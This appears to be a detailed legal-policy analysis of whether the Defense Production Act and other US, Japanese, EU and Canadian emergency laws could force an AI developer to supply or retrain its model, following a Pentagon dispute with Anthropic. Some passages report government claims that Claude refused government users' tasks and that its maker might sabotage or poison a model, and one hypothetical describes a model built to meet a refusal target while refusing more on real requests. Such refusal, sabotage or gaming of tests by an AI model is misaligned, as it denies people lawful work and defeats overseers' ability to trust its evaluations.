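A Senate defense panel proposed limiting the government's direct equity investments, creating an oversight board and requiring regular briefings, according to Williams's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). Davidson, the House bill's sponsor, has tried to attach his whole bill to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

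### The House bill's rule on software

H.R. 7688 has one provision specifically for software. Agencies that buy software with money appropriated under the act would have to choose commercially available off-the-shelf products. They could buy other software if no such product met their requirements, cost less than the alternatives or was practicable to obtain.

Ordinary procurement law defines an off-the-shelf product as one that a company sells to the public in substantial quantities and offers to the government without modification. The commercial version of Claude would probably qualify, if access to a hosted model counts as buying software. Claude Gov would not qualify, because Anthropic trained it specially for national security customers. A new variant that does not refuse requests would not qualify either.

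The rule would therefore push officials towards models already on the market, including those of Anthropic's rivals. They could still commission a special variant, because the agency writes the requirements. If the agency insisted on a model trained to accept a certain kind of request, and nobody sold one, the exception would apply. The rule covers only money appropriated under the act, so it would not apply to a rated order paid for from the Pentagon's ordinary budget.

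The bill would also shift responsibility for making the section 303 findings from the President to a member of the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body. The Treasury Secretary would take over management of the act's fund from the Defense Secretary, and the balance the fund could carry from one year to the next would rise from $750 million to $2 billion. The bill would bar Title III assistance to any company in which the President, the Vice President, a committee member or certain relatives hold at least 20 percent of a class of equity.

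### Reports on AI training

Section 705 lets the President demand from "any person" the information he considers necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. The power also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department has long used it to survey industries. In November 2026, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on the obstacles to 3D printing for defense. According to Newsroom America, the survey falls under the act.

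President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, applied the power to AI. It told Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very capable general-purpose models with potential military or security risks. They had to report three kinds of information:

- their training activities, and how they protected the training process against theft and tampering;
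- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of safety tests in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm, with any steps taken in response.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to carry out 10²⁶ operations. Training would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical speed.

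In January 2024 the administration moved to put the safety-test reporting requirement into effect (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would have had to report whether it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above the speed threshold, within the next six months. Commerce would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

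The main legal objection was that Biden was using a production law to regulate safety. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the act, but the government was not trying to buy the models or increase their supply. Commerce answered that the armed forces would depend on such models, so the government had to know whether the companies making them were reliable and secure. That is a good answer for the reports on security, since a stolen model is a defense problem, but it is less convincing for tests of harms unconnected with defense.

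Companies also had practical reasons to object. The reports would have revealed unreleased products and put descriptions of many developers' security in one place, making them a target for spies. The act ordinarily requires such information to be kept confidential, but hackers could still steal it.

No court settled these objections. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, calling it a burden on innovation, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce never issued the final rule.

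H.R. 7688 would make a similar order harder to defend. It would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705 and allow industry studies to collect only "essential" information. A developer could then argue that quarterly reports on its training plans are not essential to finding out what American industry can produce.

### Why reporting is a weak precedent for compulsion

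In the 2023 order, a President treated AI developers as subject to the act more than two years before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. But the order does little to settle whether a model is a material or a service, because section 705 lets the government question anyone who has relevant information. That could include a bank or a university that sells nothing the government might order.

The order required companies to report test results, but it did not forbid them to release a model that did badly or require them to sell to the government. Title I, by contrast, affects what a company must sell and to whom. A court could therefore have upheld the reporting requirement without deciding anything about compelled acceptance of orders or allocation.

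The government might try to use section 705 to get the weights themselves. The section lets it inspect records and property as well as ask questions, and a weights file is arguably a record. Inspecting the file to check that it is secure might fall within this power. Copying it to run the model would not be an inspection in any ordinary sense, because the government would be using the product rather than learning about it. The 2023 order required companies to report who held the weights and how they protected them, but not to hand over the file.

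Section 705 could still help the government prepare a stronger demand. Officials who did not know how Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain requests could ask for documents about that training, if they could connect their questions to a purpose under the act. They could then draft a much more precise order to retrain Claude. Anthropic would have to answer the questions even if it planned to fight the order.

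### Agreements among competitors

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some that would help the armed forces. If two missile makers agree which of them will buy a scarce part this year, they may speed up production, but they have also stopped competing for the part. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under an approved voluntary agreement. During the pandemic, FEMA used such agreements to coordinate how makers and distributors of medical supplies shared information.

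Before officials can consult companies about a voluntary agreement, which no company has to join, the President must find that the national defense, or the country's preparations for it, may face a direct threat. Officials also need the Attorney General's approval to consult the companies, and they must consult the Federal Trade Commission. The agreement can take effect only if the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.

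President Trump made the required finding for munitions on 11 June 2026. The determination in the Federal Register (2026) cites limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and long waits for parts, and authorizes the Defense Secretary to arrange agreements. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, as saying the aim was to let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". He had been pushing for this for nine months.

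Software companies might take part in a munitions agreement. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) lists guidance systems among the parts in shortest supply, and these contain software. The Pentagon might argue that the determination also covers AI outside munitions, because the sentence giving the Defense Secretary authority refers to agreements for the national defense in general. But the only threat the President described was in the munitions industry, so an agreement among AI developers would be legally safer with a separate finding.

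Such an agreement could be useful for AI safety and security. Suppose four developers learn that thieves are trying to steal their model weights. They can usually warn one another about the attacks with little antitrust risk. If they also agree not to release a model until it passes a common security test, they are restricting what they sell, and customers or smaller rivals might sue. An approved agreement would protect them from antitrust liability for actions they take under it. It could also survive a lapse in the rest of the act, since the Congressional Research Service lists section 708 among the permanent provisions.

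Existing proposals to use the act for AI, including those from Baker and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, mostly concern the supply of chips and computing power. H.R. 7688 would set up a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology to study AI and other fields. The subcommittee would analyze effects on defense and ways to fill gaps in supply, but it would have no power to set safety standards.

The bill would also make voluntary agreements quicker to arrange. It would remove the ten-day minimum for consulting the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission before officials approach companies, and delete detailed procedural rules from section 708, including the requirement to announce meetings in advance. These changes would help in an emergency, but they would make it harder for outsiders to learn what a group of powerful AI companies was planning.

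Section 708 offers little help to developers who want to resist the government together. If Anthropic and its rivals agreed to forbid the use of their models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could complain that its suppliers had stopped competing on contract terms. To get the act's antitrust protection, the companies would need approval from the same administration that wanted the restriction removed. Each company can adopt the restriction alone, but it risks losing the contract to a competitor that does not.

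## Penalties, court review and the force of a threat

If a company refused a Title I order outright, the government would have to prosecute it or ask a court to make it comply. Prosecution would cost a large company very little, but a court order could be very expensive. A company that thought a Title I order unlawful would therefore probably obey it and sue at once.

### The fine and the injunction

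Section 103 of the DPA, codified as section 4513 of title 50, makes it a crime to willfully disobey a Title I order. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for an organization to $200,000, or to twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. Prosecutors could also charge each refused order separately.

These sums are small compared with the business at stake. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put the value of Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon at up to $200 million, as much as 20,000 times the $10,000 fine. Prison would threaten executives personally, but prosecutors would have to prove that an executive acted willfully, which ordinarily means knowing the conduct was illegal. An executive who rejected an order on one of the grounds in Commerce's rules, after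 a lawyer advised that the ground applied, would have a good defense. That defense would weaken once Commerce told the company in writing that the ground did not apply.

Section 706, codified as section 4556, is the stronger enforcement tool. It lets the President ask a federal court to order compliance, and once he shows a violation, an injunction or other order "shall be granted". In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that nearly identical words in a wartime price-control law did not require an injunction for every violation. A judge could decline to issue one against a department store that had overcharged by mistake and corrected its prices. An AI company that had openly refused an order would get less sympathy than the store, but it could still argue that the order was unlawful and that it had therefore not violated the Act.

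A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it a growing sum until it obeys. In 2023 a federal court fined Twitter $350,000 for handing over records from Donald Trump's account three days late. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, so the total would have passed $50 million on the tenth day.

### Complying under protest

Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, thinks a company in Anthropic's position would most likely comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within days, and it normally lasts up to two weeks while the court considers a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case ends.

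The company could also ask Commerce for an exception on grounds of exceptional hardship. Such a request would not replace a lawsuit, because the DPAS requires the company to keep complying while Commerce considers it, unless Commerce grants relief in writing.

Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain-risk designation give some idea of how quickly courts act. The company sued in California on 9 March 2026 and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 13 working days later. A supplier has 15 working days to answer an ordinary rated order, so a company that sued on the day it received one might have a ruling before its answer was due. In a separate suit, the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's emergency request and more than six months to decide the case.

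The restraining order would be most urgent if the government wanted a copy of the weights, because the company would need the order before delivering anything.

### What a judge could review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their actions. Section 709 of the DPA, codified as section 4559, exempts DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures and instead requires a public comment period of at least 30 days, which an agency can waive temporarily in urgent circumstances. The exemption does not mention the APA's separate chapter on judicial review, so a company could ask a court to set aside an order from Commerce or the Pentagon as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. If the President signed the order himself, the company would have to sue the officials who carried it out, because the Supreme Court does not treat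 the President as an agency.

The government would reply that section 101(a) leaves the decision to the President, who may act as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate". It could cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a law that let the CIA's director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable". The Supreme Court held that courts could not review such a dismissal under the APA but could still hear the employee's constitutional claims. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, rely on the constitutional part of that ruling to argue that Anthropic could raise constitutional claims even under a statute that seems to bar review.

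*Webster* would protect the President's judgment that the armed forces need a particular model, but would do much less to protect the government's view that the model's weights are a "material" or that "acceptance" covers a product the company has never made. Both of those views concern what Congress authorized, which judges now decide without deferring to the agency.

Courts also disagree about how far to defer to the government on the facts. The California court accepted that it owed the Pentagon deference on national security, but said even "maximum deference" could not make up for evidence missing from the record. In the Washington case, two of the three judges doubted at the May hearing that they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A company resisting a DPA order might have some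 choice of court, because the DPA, unlike the designation statute in the Washington case, does not send challenges to the D.C. Circuit. The company could sue in a district court near its headquarters.

### Enforcing an order against people who write software

A judge who orders a steel mill to deliver 5,000 tons of plate can check whether the plate arrived. It is almost as easy to check whether an AI company has deleted a clause or switched off a filter. Compliance with an order to retrain a model is harder to check, because the company could technically comply while achieving very little.

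The order binds the company and does not require any particular engineer to work on the model. An injunction also binds employees who know about it, so an engineer who sabotaged the retraining could be in contempt. But courts do not force people to stay in a job, and an engineer who resigned would no longer be bound by the order. The government might not find more willing engineers at a rival company, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

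Employees who stayed would make many small decisions that no court could supervise, such as which training examples to use and when to stop training. A company could assign its least experienced team or run every optional test before delivery, and the government would struggle to prove that either was disobedience. To win a contempt ruling, the government ordinarily needs clear and convincing evidence that the company broke an unambiguous order.

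Suppose the order requires a model that declines no more than 2 percent of 500 sample requests. The company delivers one that declines 1 percent of them, but analysts find that it declines 6 percent of their real requests and answers others in a few useless sentences. The company has met the target, but the Pentagon still lacks the model it wanted. A judge could appoint an expert to examine the model, but the expert would have to decide whether a short answer was a disguised refusal, a limit on the model's ability or a side effect of the retraining.

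According to evidence in the California case, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic's only role in this testing is to respond to their feedback.

Test results would be awkward evidence for both sides in a dispute over retraining. In the designation case, the government argued that AI is so opaque that a supplier could hide changes from the tests, and Anthropic presented the testing as thorough. To enforce a DPA order, the government would have to rely on the same tests to prove that a safety feature was still there, while Anthropic would want to stress how much the tests miss.

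### Who pays if something goes wrong?

Section 707, codified as section 4557, protects a company from "damages or penalties" for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This makes it much safer to comply under protest, because a company that wins its lawsuit is not liable for having obeyed in the meantime.

The simplest use of the shield is against claims by customers whose orders were put behind government work. In the 1960s Eastern Air Lines ordered jets from the company that became McDonnell Douglas, and many arrived late as the Vietnam War drew parts and labor into military production. Officials had often asked suppliers informally, rather than by formal order, to put military work first. Eastern won about $24.5 million at trial. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court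 threw out the award and ordered a new trial. It held that delays caused by informal requests could be excused, since the manufacturers knew that the government could turn the requests into formal orders. McDonnell Douglas still had to show that military work had caused the delays.

A cloud customer who lost servers to a rated order would be in much the same position as Eastern. The law is much less clear for someone injured by software without its safeguards, who would not be a displaced customer.

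The Supreme Court has not decided whether section 707 protects companies only against customers whose orders they delay, though it came close in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Hercules and another chemical company had made Agent Orange to the military's specifications under DPA orders. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. The two companies then tried to recover their share and their legal costs from the government, relying partly on section 707. The Court ruled against them, six to two. It held that the section gives a company a defense when someone sues it, but does not make the government pay if the company settles or loses. It did not rule on the government's argument that the section covers only claims by customers whose orders were delayed.

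The wording favors broader protection, because "damages" is not limited to broken contracts and "indirectly" is broad. "Penalties" might also protect a developer if a state tried to fine it for removing safeguards it had publicly promised to keep. But a court might hesitate to leave an injured bystander with nobody to sue, especially since the government has its own immunities.

If the shield covers such injuries, its value would depend on what the order required. Suppose the government makes Anthropic drop its limit on autonomous weapons, and a weapon that uses the unchanged model kills the wrong people. Anthropic supplied the model because of the order, so the deaths are clearly connected to its compliance. Suppose instead that the order requires Anthropic to retrain the model, and Anthropic does so carelessly, producing a version that gives a military clinic dangerous medical advice. The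 victim would argue that the harm came from the carelessness, which the order did not require.

Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a government contractor can also escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defense would be weaker if the order listed tasks and left the training method to Anthropic, although the government could more easily defend such an order against a free-speech claim. Anthropic would be wise to ask for detailed specifications, put its warnings in writing, and seek an express promise that the government would cover its losses.

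### A threat without an order

Officials may not need to issue an order. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that potential authority can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

A threat is also harder to challenge than an order. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review final decisions, and a warning given in a meeting does not count as a final decision. A company with a real fear of prosecution can sometimes ask a court to declare its rights in advance, but the judge may decline because there is no order to assess. In February, Anthropic had three days to respond and did not know whether the government wanted it to change the contract or the model.

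A company that gives way informally also takes a legal risk. If it signed new terms under pressure and someone later sued it over the results, it would look like a willing seller. *Eastern* would support its claim to the liability shield in section 707, but that case concerned a long-standing practice of putting military orders first, and the section mentions only rules, regulations and orders. A company that has decided to yield therefore has good reason to ask for a written order first.

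The events of February are weak evidence for Baker's point. Anthropic refused, the government issued no order, and the rival developers that accepted "any lawful use" had reportedly agreed before Hegseth made his threat. The supply-chain-risk designation was a much more frightening prospect than a Defense Production Act order. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and it heard from more than 100 worried corporate customers.

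*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) limits officials' use of threats. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association's lawsuit to proceed. It held that officials violate the First Amendment if they try to punish or suppress speech through what a listener could reasonably understand as a threat of government action.

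Hegseth's warning was certainly a threat, and he had the power to carry out at least part of it. But he was demanding a contract term, and the D.C. Circuit treats refusing a term as conduct. On that view, *Vullo* would not apply unless Anthropic could show that its public statements were the real target. There is some evidence that they were. Brown's *Pentagon to Anthropic* repeats an Axios report that a senior official wanted Anthropic to "pay a price" for making the Pentagon go to the trouble of cutting ties. That remark is consistent with a claim of punishment, but it leaves unclear whether the punishment was for speaking or for refusing the term.

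The California court used *Vullo* in Anthropic's favor. The government had argued that nothing said in connection with a contract negotiation could be protected speech. The court answered that *Vullo* had already rejected the idea that the First Amendment stops applying when officials target a company's business relationships.

### Two designations and two results

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply Anthropic's computing power, so the ban, taken literally,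 could have shut the company down.

Hegseth then made formal designations under two statutes, which is why Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system | Sabotage or other manipulation of covered information technology |
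| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Required, but the agency can delay it if the need is urgent |
| Where the company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

The government had narrowed its position by then. It conceded in the California case that Hegseth had no authority to ban all business with Anthropic, though he never withdrew the ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon and could even use it, under a general license, to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems.

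Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by an enemy and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that it had considered milder measures. Its own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic.

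She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext for punishing the company's public criticism. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might poison a future version.

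Lin also counted the DPA threat against the government, reasoning that if Claude was essential to national security, its maker could hardly be a saboteur.

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute and viewed the facts differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

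Lin had considered similar incidents and gave them little weight. She treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem Anthropic had helped fix. The dispute over the operation came from one executive's question to another contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Her account of the events is more detailed and more convincing. But a court that defers to the Pentagon does not need proof of bad intent to find some risk that a model will refuse a task.

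The government can make its case without calling Anthropic an enemy. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who predicted that the designation would fail, accept that such a supplier could become a "single point of failure", but they say the Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor.

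The weak point in the D.C. Circuit's ruling is its possible breadth, because nearly every software supplier limits what its product will do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words point to different threats. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and at the hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach," according to Whitford (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November.

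### What the rulings mean for a DPA order

Neither court ruled on the DPA. If the government now ordered Anthropic to supply Claude, the company would quote the President's statement of 27 February, "We don't need it, we don't want it", and ask how the armed forces could need a product they had excluded as a danger.

The government can defend an order about contract terms fairly well. The D.C. Circuit attributed the danger largely to Anthropic's restrictions, so an order lifting them would reduce the danger and let the Pentagon use a model it values. An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. The government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to suit its own moral views, whatever the contract required. It would be strange to force the same company to build a new model for the military.

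In some ways, a DPA order would be easier to defend than the designations were. Title I does not require the government to consider milder measures or to show that anyone might commit sabotage. An order that only required Anthropic to supply its existing service would also look less like punishment than a ban on doing business with the company.

But Lin's reasoning about pretext would apply to a DPA order too. The government would risk the same result if an official announced on social media that a company would be punished for its arrogance and had the legal findings written the following week. It would do better to make its findings first, describe a specific military need, and explain why the suppliers that already accept its terms could not meet that need. Title I does not expressly require that explanation.

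In the California case, Lin rejected Anthropic's general claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. A company challenging a DPA order would therefore do better to argue from the words of section 101(a) and Commerce's own rules.

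## Other emergency supply laws, in the United States and abroad

If a court rejected a DPA order for Claude, or Congress let the act expire, the government might look for a similar power in another statute. Three older US laws let the President direct private companies in an emergency, and Japan, the European Union and Canada have their own supply laws. An AI company would want to know whether each law covers software, can force a sale, and lets the government decide what the product is.

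| Law | Covers software? | Can force a sale? | Can dictate the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 4882 (US) | Only as a "product" | Yes, in war or when war is imminent | Yes, including its kind and quality |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 (US) | Only as an "article" | Yes, for the armed forces | Yes, including its kind and quality |
| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | No, only the networks that carry it | No, but the government can take control of networks | No |
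| Economic Security Promotion Act (Japan) | Yes, by name | No | Only through conditions on subsidies |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (EU) | Perhaps, if the Council lists it | Only after the company accepts | No |
| Chips Act (EU) | No | Yes, from certain chip factories | Not beyond what the factory can make |
| Defence Production Act (Canada) | Not by name | Not through its purchasing powers | Only by agreement |

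### Orders backed by seizure

Under section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Industrial mobilization*), the President can order "necessary products or materials" from any person or manufacturing industry in wartime or when war is imminent. The recipient must put the order ahead of all others. If a company refuses, the government can take over its plant. Disobedience carries up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

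This section, unlike the DPA, makes clear that a company cannot refuse an order just because it has never made the product. It covers products "of the type usually produced or capable of being produced" by the company. The government can also seize a plant if the owner will not make the "kind, quantity, or quality" of supplies ordered. An order for a version of Claude that refuses fewer requests would fit this wording better than the wording of section 101(a) of the DPA. The wording goes back to the National Defense Act of 1916, so Congress could have copied it into the DPA in 1950. A company resisting a DPA order for a new product could argue that Congress chose different words. The government would answer that section 101(a)'s phrase, "capable of their performance", means much the same.

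The section does not define war or require Congress to declare one. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit described the military as obtaining AI during a war, which would have helped the government argue that it met the condition.

The President can use Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 without a war. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the President must decide that prompt delivery of "articles or materials" is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission. The company has to fill the order by the President's deadline or as soon as possible afterwards. It can lose its plant if it fails to produce the "kind or quality" ordered. The President can also place an order with a plant that does not yet make the product, if he determines that the owner could readily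 convert the plant.

An order above $25 million requires advance notice to the armed services committees and a wait of 60 days while Congress is in session. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon could place smaller orders. The section also lets either chamber block a large order by resolution, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot overrule the executive in this way.

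The main obstacle for the government is that neither statute mentions services. Hosted access to Claude, the mildest demand and the easiest to make under the DPA, would therefore be hard to order under these older laws. The most intrusive demands, for a file of model weights or a newly trained model delivered as a file, fit the statutes better because a file more plausibly counts as a "product" or an "article".

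Seizure is also a clumsy sanction against an AI company. Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon and Google, and section 18 covers only a plant or facility "of such person", so officials might find little to seize except offices. Title 10 also covers a plant that the company operates but does not own. If officials took over a data center that held a copy of Claude, they could argue that the power to run a plant includes the power to use the files inside it. That would be the closest thing in current US law to requisitioning the weights. But both statutes allow seizure so that the government can produce goods, and answering an analyst's questions is hard to describe as producing goods.

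Neither statute has an end date, so both would remain in force if the DPA lapsed. On 8 January 1991, when the DPA had lapsed and the Gulf War was about to begin, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under section 18. Commerce lists both statutes among the legal bases for the DPAS. They are less useful for getting around a limit in the DPA. In *Youngstown*, the government conceded that it had not met the conditions of section 18, and the Supreme Court treated that statute as one of the methods Congress had provided and Truman had not used.

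### Wartime control of communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President emergency powers over communications networks. According to the text on GovInfo, the President can order telephone companies and other carriers to give priority to essential defense communications during a war. If he proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close wire communication facilities or put them under the control of a government department. His similar power over radio stations also applies in a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency".

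The government has used such powers. U.S. Congress' *Powers of President*, a report on the 1942 amendment that added wire facilities, notes that the President had received authority to take over wire systems in the First World War. Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations. Today the section has a more routine use as the basis for rules on how broadcasters and cellular companies support emergency alerts, according to FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*.

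JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the President's authority under the section "sweeping and perhaps troubling". That authority is sweeping for network operators but would have little effect on a company such as Anthropic. An order could put the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of other internet traffic, but Anthropic would still decide whether to answer them.

The government might try to classify a data center as a wire communication facility and take control of it. The act's definition of wire communication offers some support for this, because it includes facilities and services "incidental to" transmission. But a data center that runs an AI model mostly produces answers, and other companies transmit them. The radio provision mentions any device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which describes every computer, but the power to close or control such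 devices covers only those suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress was worried in 1951 about signals that could guide an enemy.

The government could still use Section 706 to cut an AI company off from its customers by closing the networks that connect them. That would be a serious power in a crisis, but it would restrict supply rather than secure it.

### Japan names programs

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 avoids the American argument over whether software is a product by explicitly including programs. Article 7 lets the cabinet designate "critical products (including programs)" if people's lives or the economy depend on them and Japan relies too heavily on foreign sources for them, or is likely to (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security Through Integrated Implementation*, 2022). The first 11 products the cabinet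 designated, in December 2022, included cloud programs, fertilizers, semiconductors and aircraft parts, according to METI, the economy ministry.

Japanese law defines a cloud program as one used in a system that makes computers available over a network for other people's information processing. METI's policy for these programs, *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて電子計算機（入出力装置を含む。）を他人の情報処理の用に供するシステムに用いるプログラムに係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023), distinguishes applications from the basic programs that control servers and data centers. It directs support to the basic programs and to the advanced computers that companies need to develop them.

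The definition is wide enough to cover hosted AI. METI announced a round of subsidies in *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), where it described generative AI as one kind of cloud program and warned that a constraint on its supply could have an "enormous impact" on the country.

Japan listed cloud programs because it was worried about relying on foreign providers, whereas the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, an American supplier that was willing to sell. METI found that companies with their main operations in Japan held only about 30 percent of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and that their share was falling. It feared that a foreign provider might stop its service or that someone abroad might gain improper access to Japanese data.

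### What Japan does with software

The Japanese government mostly pays for capacity. Submitting a plan is voluntary, and a company whose plan the minister approves can receive subsidies or cheap loans. In June 2023 the data-center company Sakura Internet won a grant of up to 6.8 billion yen for cloud programs, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023). In April 2024 METI approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five AI computing projects, with about 50.1 billion going to Sakura and most of the rest to the telecommunications company KDDI and the cloud provider Highreso.

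By 19 May 2026, ministers had approved 149 plans, including 42 for batteries, 27 for semiconductors and 11 for cloud programs, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *サプライチェーン強靱化に向けた更なる措置* (2026), a paper on strengthening supply chains. The total budget for the 16 products then on the list was about 2.56 trillion yen.

METI attaches detailed conditions to the money. Under the policy as revised in February 2024, a company that seeks support for computers coming into service between late 2025 and March 2028 must plan for at least 7.5 exaflops, or 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at theoretical peak. That is less than a tenth of the speed at which President Biden's 2023 order made companies report a computing cluster. The company must also:

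- plan for at least 100 users of the cloud service;
- manage the service mainly from Japan;
- charge less than the market price, so that start-ups can use it;
- keep the project going for at least three years.

To get subsidies for basic cloud programs, companies must offer services that can give customers, on request, a clear view of how the system is set up and run and some control over it. The government therefore shapes the software, but only for companies that choose to apply. If a company departs from its plan, the minister can withdraw approval, and the agency that pays the subsidies then takes steps such as recovering the money. None of these conditions concerns what an AI model may refuse to do. METI could presumably add one that does, but a developer that objected could do without the subsidy.

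The provisions that look compulsory are mild. A minister can ask any company that produces, imports or sells a product in the ministry's field for a report on its supply. The company "must endeavor to comply", which is weaker than the duty to answer under section 705 of the DPA. Companies with approved plans must report their progress every year. If supply breaks down, METI expects these companies to try to increase capacity, taking their business circumstances into account.

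If private efforts are not enough, the minister can designate a product for special measures, including a government stockpile. For some products vital to survival, the minister can release the stock below the market price when foreign actions cause a shortage. METI's policy also provides for special measures for cloud programs. A stockpile would help less with cloud programs than with fertilizer, because a stored program needs computers to run on and updates to stay secure.

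The strictest software provisions in Japan's law concern which software to keep out. Under a separate chapter on essential services such as electricity, gas and water, the government screens certain equipment and programs before operators install them or contract out their maintenance, because a hostile state could use them to disrupt the service. The government can issue recommendations and orders to the operators. This resembles the supply-chain-risk designation more than the DPA, because it restricts what a customer may use and does not make any supplier sell.

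### The 2026 amendment

Japan's parliament amended the act on 10 June 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the changes, *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要（サプライチェーン強靱化）について* (2026), the supply provisions take effect within six months of 17 June, so by mid-December.

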